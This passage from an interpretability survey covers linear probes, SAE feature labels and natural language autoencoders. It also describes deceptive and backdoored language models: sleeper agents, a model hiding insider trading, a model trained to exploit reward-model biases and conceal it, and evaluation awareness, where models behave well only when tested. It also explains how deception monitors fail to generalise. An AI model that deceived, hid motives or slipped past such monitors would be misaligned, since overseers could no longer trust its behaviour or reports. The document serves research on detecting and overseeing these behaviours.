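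More queries can distinguish the tied explanations. If researchers force $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that keeps only $A$. When some explanation answers every query exactly, as in this case, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, it is hard to know which queries to add.

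Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm may find all this too pragmatic, but the paper argues that they need identifiability more than anyone, because they want the evidence to single out that algorithm.

Even a unique answer can be false. In Olah's toy, the training loss favours the datapoint feature, so transcoders trained from different seeds would probably all learn it. They would match each other and score well on the training data while misdescribing the layer. Comparing them with the layer at $(0.7,1,1,0,\ldots)$ would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to test that input.

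## Does a linear probe show what a network uses?

A linear probe can show that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses the property. Researchers fit the probe to some of their labelled activations and test it on the rest. A good score means that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the property. The network's later layers play no part in the test, so the score would be the same if they didn't use the property.

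Many papers report the AUROC (or AUC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Barez and colleagues point out that a low AUROC can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

### What the weights describe

People sometimes read a probe's weights as a map of where the network stores the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this is a mistake. Their example comes from brain recordings, but it works just as well for two units of a neural network. Unit 1 carries a signal $s$ plus some noise $d$, and unit 2 carries only the same noise:

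$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The best probe computes $x_1-x_2=s$, so its weights are 1 and −1. Unit 2 contains no signal, yet it gets as much weight as unit 1 because subtracting it cancels the noise. Suppose $s$ is 1 or −1, $d$ is 3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally common. The best cutoff on unit 1 alone then identifies $s$ only 75% of the time, while the difference between the units always does.

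In a second example, the unit without the signal gets twice the weight of the other. Its correlation with the correct label is 0.04 and the other unit's is 0.83, but the best combination of the two reaches 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also give a correction. If $\hat s=w^\top x$ is the probe's output and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

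describes how strongly each unit varies with that output. In the case with weights 1 and −1, this gives $a=(1,0)$, which correctly locates the signal in unit 1. The correction does assume that the probe extracted the right thing to begin with.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using the difference between two average activations as the probe's weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detection, tests a probe whose weights are the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. In the second brain example, such a probe would put all its weight on the unit with the signal, but it would separate the classes less well than the best probe. So the weights that classify best may not best describe where a property appears.

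Neither set of weights shows what the next layer uses. To recover $s$, the next layer would also have to subtract unit 2, so a network could rely heavily on a unit that carries no signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the same difficulty affects common methods for explaining nonlinear models.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

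A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict these tags. The network couldn't have learned the random tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

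Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can memorise nearly any tags it is given. When predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the largest probe did slightly better on the random version of the task than on the real one.

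Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real ones. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The objection is fair, because a high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did.

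Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they weren't relying only on position.

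### Properties that a network doesn't need

Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they trained them only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A small nonlinear probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. Its accuracy was 82.9% in a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary sentences.

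Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance, as probe scores on randomised networks also are.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which makes sense, because training doesn't push a network with spare capacity to discard it.

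### Removing the property

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers can delete the property from the activations and run the remaining layers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. If a probe has a single direction $w$, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Deleting one probe's directions is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually predict the property from other directions. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which means training a probe, deleting its directions and repeating until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

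Before any deletion, BERT identified 94% of words correctly. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
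| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to say much about this.

These scores are for words that were in BERT's input. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, it got 57.7% right. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little.

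The figures for grammatical dependency are much less informative than they look, because INLP deleted 738 directions and this version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, so little of the activation remained. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than INLP in two of them. For instance, BERT identified 14.6% of words after INLP's 45-class part-of-speech deletion, but only 4.9% after deleting the same number of random directions.

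They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE deletes about as many directions and provably removes everything a linear probe could use. For the 45 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while random deletion left it at about 94%. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but considerably less than the 2020 figures suggested.

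Deleting random directions may be too weak a control for these methods. Forty-five random directions out of 768 contain only about 6% of the variation in the activations, whereas the directions between class averages probably contain much more. A stricter control would delete directions that contain as much variation but are unrelated to grammar. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also have evidence from supplying the correct labels again and retraining part of the model, after which accuracy recovered to about 97%. However, the retraining might also have compensated for other deleted information.

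A deletion that does no damage is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may have a second copy of the deleted information, or another route to the same answer. It could also read the property from a nonlinear encoding that a linear deletion leaves intact.

### Used but hard to decode

Probes can also miss information that a network uses, so researchers can't rely on probe accuracy as a first filter and test only the properties that pass. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the states at the objects' positions changed the network's answer, although probes could barely decode the count from those states. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the states there no longer affected the answer. The network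 had probably already moved the information to a special position from which it reads the answer.

In BERT, the layer where linear probes are most accurate also differs from the layer where deleting information has the largest effect. *LEACE* (2023) found that deleting part-of-speech information had the largest effect in layer 11, while earlier studies had found that linear probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers. Using probe accuracy to choose which layer to study would therefore have led to the wrong layer.

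*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests networks on nested brackets, a task whose requirements researchers can work out. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to identify the last open bracket. Probes could decode which bracket this was, along with the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the tree they form. Deleting the directions for depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it. The two results aren't quite comparable, because blocking attention is a different intervention from deleting a direction.

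Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to be deceptive and had it label 1,600 statements "True" or "False". They then used an SAE to divide the activations into features, which they ranked first by how well each feature's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

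Next they deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed about 1%.

Part of this gap was inevitable, because features had to affect the answer to count as shared. The gap was also smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2% against 8.5%. A feature's alignment with the probe's weights also doesn't reflect how active the feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both the weights and the activations, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, but the probe was more informative when combined with the activations.

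### Probes for deception and truth

For safety, the most important probes are those meant to detect lying or deception. An early success involved "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that the resulting direction detected triggered misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The high score is therefore weak evidence that this direction represents danger.

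Probes have also transferred to more realistic deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, but the researchers still didn't consider the probes a robust defence.

A probe can score perfectly because of how its dataset was built. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history detected lies about geography and science with an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie in the data came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. A classifier that used only the prompt's word count would probably have scored very well too.

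A probe's scores can fall sharply when the test data look less like the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks did much worse on such data. Training on more varied writing styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles left out of training, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the drop, rather than a limitation of linear probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on role-play, likewise finds that they differ mainly in their training data. It adds that some "deception" probes are in effect lie detectors because of the examples they were trained on.

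Better data may not produce a single probe that detects every type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those matches after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable if people know the type of deception in advance. The choice of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

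A monitor can be useful without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues defend probes on these grounds, since a safety filter only has to flag dangerous cases. But whether the network uses the decoded state affects how far people can trust the monitor. If the network can't deceive without that state, the probe should keep working on new kinds of deception. If the state merely tends to accompany deception in the training examples, the network could deceive in a new situation while the probe's score stayed low.

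### When does a decoded state count as a belief?

Philosophers have proposed standards for claims that go beyond decoding. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding set three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four for calling an internal state belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Some of these conditions concern resemblance, and others require an intervention:

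| Proposal | Condition | How researchers could test it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Information | Decode the property with a probe | Similarity |
| Harding | Use | Delete the property and see whether behaviour changes | Causal |
| Harding | Possible misrepresentation | Set the state to a wrong value and see whether the network makes the matching mistake | Causal |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy | Compare the decoded values with the facts | Similarity |
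| Herrmann and Levinstein | Coherence | Compare the values for related statements | Similarity |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Uniformity | Use the same probe on different subjects | Similarity |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Use | Change the state and see whether the output follows | Causal |

Accuracy is a sensible requirement for a probe of a network's beliefs only on statements that the network probably knows. If a network has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe for its beliefs should mark that statement as true, but a test against the facts would count this as an error. Harding's condition of possible misrepresentation addresses the same issue by requiring that a representation can be wrong. Smoke doesn't meet this condition, because it carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. When a representation is wrong, the system that relies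 on it should go wrong in the corresponding way.

A coherence test checks whether a probe's outputs have the same structure as probabilities. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. This test can expose bad probes. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. But a probe can be coherent without tracking truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that finds truth directions without labels by searching for a direction along which statements and their negations get opposite values. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary properties can also meet this condition. When they added a random irrelevant word to each question, the method sometimes found a direction for the word instead of for truth.

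Showing uniformity requires more of the same kind of evidence. A probe that works on geography, chemistry and history is less likely to depend on a quirk of one subject, but the probe in *Rift* passed a similar test and may have detected only the template. The results on different types of deception suggest that "deception" may not meet the uniformity condition at all, in which case it would be better to look for several narrower states.

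Only the three causal conditions involve the rest of the network, and even a successful test of use may not show what the network is using. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 shared features, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They think this removed evidence that the statements were true, but the features may simply favour the word "True" as an answer. The model was told to deceive, so losing evidence of truth might have been expected to make it say "True" more often, although it may have reversed its answers before the layer they tested. Researchers could separate the two explanations by dropping the instruction to deceive and asking whether each statement is false. Deleting evidence of truth should then produce more "True" answers, while deleting a preference for the word should still produce fewer.

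## Are the words attached to a network's states tested for truth?

Researchers test the words they attach to a network's states mostly by checking whether the words can be used to predict or reconstruct those states. A false account of what a state does can pass both tests.

Training gives an SAE's features directions and strengths but no names, so someone has to decide that a feature means "harmful requests". Most people who later use the SAE will rely on that name.

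### How features get their labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this work for GPT-2's neurons, and others soon applied the procedure to SAEs. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network, collect passages that strongly activate a feature, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. If the passages include "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat" and "60 mg", the label might be "units of measurement".

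A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activity on new passages. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe several versions of this test. In simulation, the model estimates how strongly the feature is active at each token. In detection, it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones where the feature is active.

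A label that is much too broad can still get a high score. Suppose a feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000, and a model using the feature's label correctly classifies 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the label scores 95%. But in 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the model would flag 95 of the 100 active passages and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the feature.

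A low score is ambiguous too, because either the feature or the label may be the problem. Paulo and Belrose therefore tested features without labels. They looked at four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tried to pick the odd one out. On 105 features from a small language model, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% for passages from the top tenth of a feature's activity, so labels based on the strongest examples probably describe weaker activity less well.

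These tests are also correlational. Suppose a feature is active on recipes because it tracks commands, such as "chop" and "stir". The label "cooking instructions" would predict its activity well on most text but not on a manual for assembling a wardrobe, which also contains commands. As with a probe, even perfect predictions would not show what later layers do with the feature.

A harder test is to replace the real strengths with ones a language model has predicted from the labels, then run the network. Paulo and Belrose tried this in 2025 and got mostly negative results.

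### Features that miss what their labels describe

If a feature means "harmful requests", it should be active on harmful requests in general. Standard scoring rarely detects when a feature is inactive on many of them, because the test passages where the feature is inactive are usually unrelated text, which seldom contains a harmful request.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, but no label, and asked for 10 new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

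They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were fair, they asked human judges to compare 62 that had failed to activate the feature with real activating passages, without telling the judges which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

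Only 6% of these well-labelled features had low sensitivity, which isn't alarming in itself. But Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples, and features that often became inactive when their examples were shortened. The share with low sensitivity could be higher or lower in the rest of the dictionary.

Low sensitivity may mean that the SAE has divided a concept badly, as in feature absorption. It may also mean that the network makes a distinction people don't notice, in which case the feature is fine and the label is too broad. In both cases, anyone who concludes that a request is harmless because the feature doesn't activate will make mistakes.

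Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, so here again a closer match comes with less reliable descriptions. Sensitivity also declined in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation as English text, so it needs neither the dictionary nor the separate labelling step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

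An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target network. The verbaliser receives an activation and produces a few short snippets of text about it. Researchers rescale the activation and insert it into a fixed prompt in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor receives only the text. It consists of the network's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map with a constant term, which turns its last activation into a vector $\hat h$.

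The researchers scale every activation $h$ to length one and train both parts to bring $\hat h$ close to it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, so explanations with a higher reward become more likely. Leaving aside some adjustments, the reward for explanation $z$ is

$$r(h,z)=-\|h-R(z)\|_2^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor makes from $z$. If both vectors have length one, this equals $2\cos\theta-2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. An explanation whose reconstruction has a cosine of 0.9 with the activation gets −0.2, and one with a cosine of 0.8 gets −0.4. Training favours the explanation with −0.2 even if half its statements are false and every statement in the other is true.

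Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require readable English. In early runs, the verbaliser sometimes drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" where each passage ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. After that, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its initial way of writing.

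The summaries are one model's guesses about another, based only on the text. The verbaliser therefore learned to describe a network's states from examples that nobody had checked against those states.

The warm start alone typically explains 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with scores for SAEs, because scaling the activations to length one changes the variance.

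### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations were related to the network's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The network tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already repeatedly mentioned rabbits.

They edited that explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and the difference between these gave a direction $\Delta$. They then added it to the network's activation at the line break:

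$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is real evidence that the network's state at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the explanation describes a plan, since adding a "mouse" direction may simply make the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text, and this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. (It did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.)

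In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the resulting direction, the model gave odd answers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular number to output, so it must have worked less directly than by promoting a word. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

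### Checking one claim at a time

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text that the network is reading. To see whether the reconstructor relies on them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The error rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. So the score favours true claims somewhat, but the trends were too noisy to tell whether any given claim was true.

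They would have expected this preference to reduce false claims during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about its details. For text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA correctly identified the subject but invented a reference to a specific source. Claims that recurred at several positions were also more likely to be true.

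In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in an NLA's explanations of Qwen-2.5-7B with false alternatives, instead of deleting them. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure understates how many claims matter, since when the activations were known to contain a topic, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time. But reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends more on the gist of an explanation than on its details.

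False claims can even help reconstruction. In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims, because an accurate paraphrase or translation keeps those claims.

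Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and truth separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. An explanation can therefore single out an activation very well even when most of its claims lack support.

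Some of those unsupported claims may be true of the network. If Opus 4.6 plans to use "rabbit" before the word appears, a claim about that plan is true even though the source text can't support it. The figure is therefore an error rate for claims about the text and only a rough guide to errors about the network.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. This conflicts with the flat rate Anthropic found, though the target networks and judges differed. Also, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

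True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but the two remaining directions average to zero, so the expected squared error of the reconstructor's best guess is 2 with or without the explanation. Lek and colleagues changed the training so that the reconstructor has to recover an activation from a noisy copy plus the explanation, which rewards such partial information. The change kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it still didn't reward truth directly.

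### Identifying a state and explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld present the philosophical version of this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. One identifies a state by mentioning that it is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other characterises the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can find the right vector from the list of words alone, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Deleting that claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not lower the score.

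The replacement might move the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the score then depends on where the vector moves and not on whether the claim is true. They read the deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measured closeness. The experiment also tested only claims about the input text, and none about what a state does.

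Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to characterising clauses goes too far, and it conflicts with what they accept elsewhere. Suppose "unfortunately" sometimes comes before a gentle answer and sometimes before a blunt one, and the network's activation differs between the two. The list of words can't distinguish these activations, but a true clause about softening the news can, so adding it would raise the reconstruction score. A false clause would raise the score just as much if the verbaliser used it consistently for the same activations. The score can therefore favour explanations that register a difference between states, even if they describe it incorrectly.

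An explanation can also be accurate without describing the network. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may recover the topic of a text from an activation and then infer the rest, as any reader of the text could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalisation methods and found that, on some tasks, activations added nothing to what a model could work out from the input text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their evaluations. Those evaluations can show that one NLA is more informative than another, but not that the information comes from the network's processing.

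### What the other methods confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses and checking them by other means, as they did in their case studies. They don't treat reconstruction as proof that an explanation is correct. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives similar warnings, but it also describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text" and calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The philosophical criticism applies much better to that description than to the paper.

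In one case study, Opus 4.6 used a code tool on an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the network had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence an output, supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

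In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning Russian speakers, and for one prompt they did so even before the word "vodka" appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

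These checks give good reasons to believe these particular hypotheses, and the NLA was useful for suggesting them. But the evidence for each hypothesis comes from the graph or the training data, and would be just as strong if the hypothesis had been a lucky guess. Case studies also don't give a success rate, because researchers tend to write up the hypotheses that worked.

An auditing game provides one test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with an NLA discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time. The NLA clearly helped, but most attempts still failed, and the researchers could grade them only because they had planted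 the motive themselves.

### States without an answer key

Evaluation awareness means that a network recognises that it is being tested. It matters because a network that behaves well only during tests would pass them and still be unsafe. There is no ground truth for whether a network has this recognition on a given prompt, so an explanation that mentions it cannot be checked against one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them indicated awareness. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations. Because one hit in 50 is enough, the rates are hard to interpret on their own, and the comparison between tests and ordinary use is more informative than either number. If hits were independent, a rate of only 0.6% per explanation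 would be enough to flag 26% of responses, since $1-0.994^{50}\approx0.26$.

The researchers gave three pieces of evidence for the measure. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use, it rose when they steered the network towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they steered away from it, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words, but they don't claim that the percentages measure the strength of the model's beliefs.

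Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would change in the same ways. Some of the evidence supports them. On SWE-bench, one explanation counted as aware even though it only described the text as fitting the benchmark's format. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware because they were conversations about designing evaluations, although the model itself was not being tested.

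The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned being in a test in more responses than the NLA flagged. Even the NLA's explanations at positions right next to such remarks didn't indicate awareness. So when an NLA finds no sign of awareness, that is poor evidence that the model believes the situation is real.

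Šekrst and Geld propose that reports separate identifying claims from characterising ones, and mark characterising claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also propose reporting the error rate for checkable claims and treating it as a lower bound on the rate for claims that nobody can check. Separating the claims is sensible, but the uncheckable ones could have a lower error rate. A verbaliser is more accurate about themes than about details, and it might likewise invent quotations all the time and still be right about broad states such as suspicion.

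Dingeto suggests training the target network so that chosen facts remain easy for a linear probe to read, which gives a check that doesn't depend on the verbaliser's words. In his experiments on a small Pythia model, the probe still distinguished true claims from lies when an adversary edited explanations to get high reconstruction scores (AUROC 0.95, against 0.51 without this training). But the training requires a correct answer for each example, and researchers can't provide one for whether the network believes a prompt is a test, even when they know that it is.

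Researchers could at least separate the rival interpretations by using prompts for which those interpretations predict different results. A student might paste in a benchmark question for homework, which looks like a test but isn't one. A casual chat might include evidence that the user is a safety researcher checking the model's behaviour, without using the word "test". If NLA-measured awareness were high for the homework question and low for the chat, the measure would be detecting benchmarks. If the results were reversed, the claim about awareness would be much more credible.

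## Do interventions test more than resemblance does?

Interventions test more than resemblance does because they show whether a surrogate predicts how the network responds when researchers change its internal states. Two mechanisms that agree on every ordinary input can respond differently to such a change, so interventions test the claim that a surrogate describes the network's computation better than any reconstruction score does. But researchers often use the surrogate itself to decide which states to change and what those states represent.

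### From Dallas to Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

They used a cross-layer transcoder to draw an attribution graph for this prompt, and sorted related features into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which promote "Austin" together with the "say a capital" features. The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

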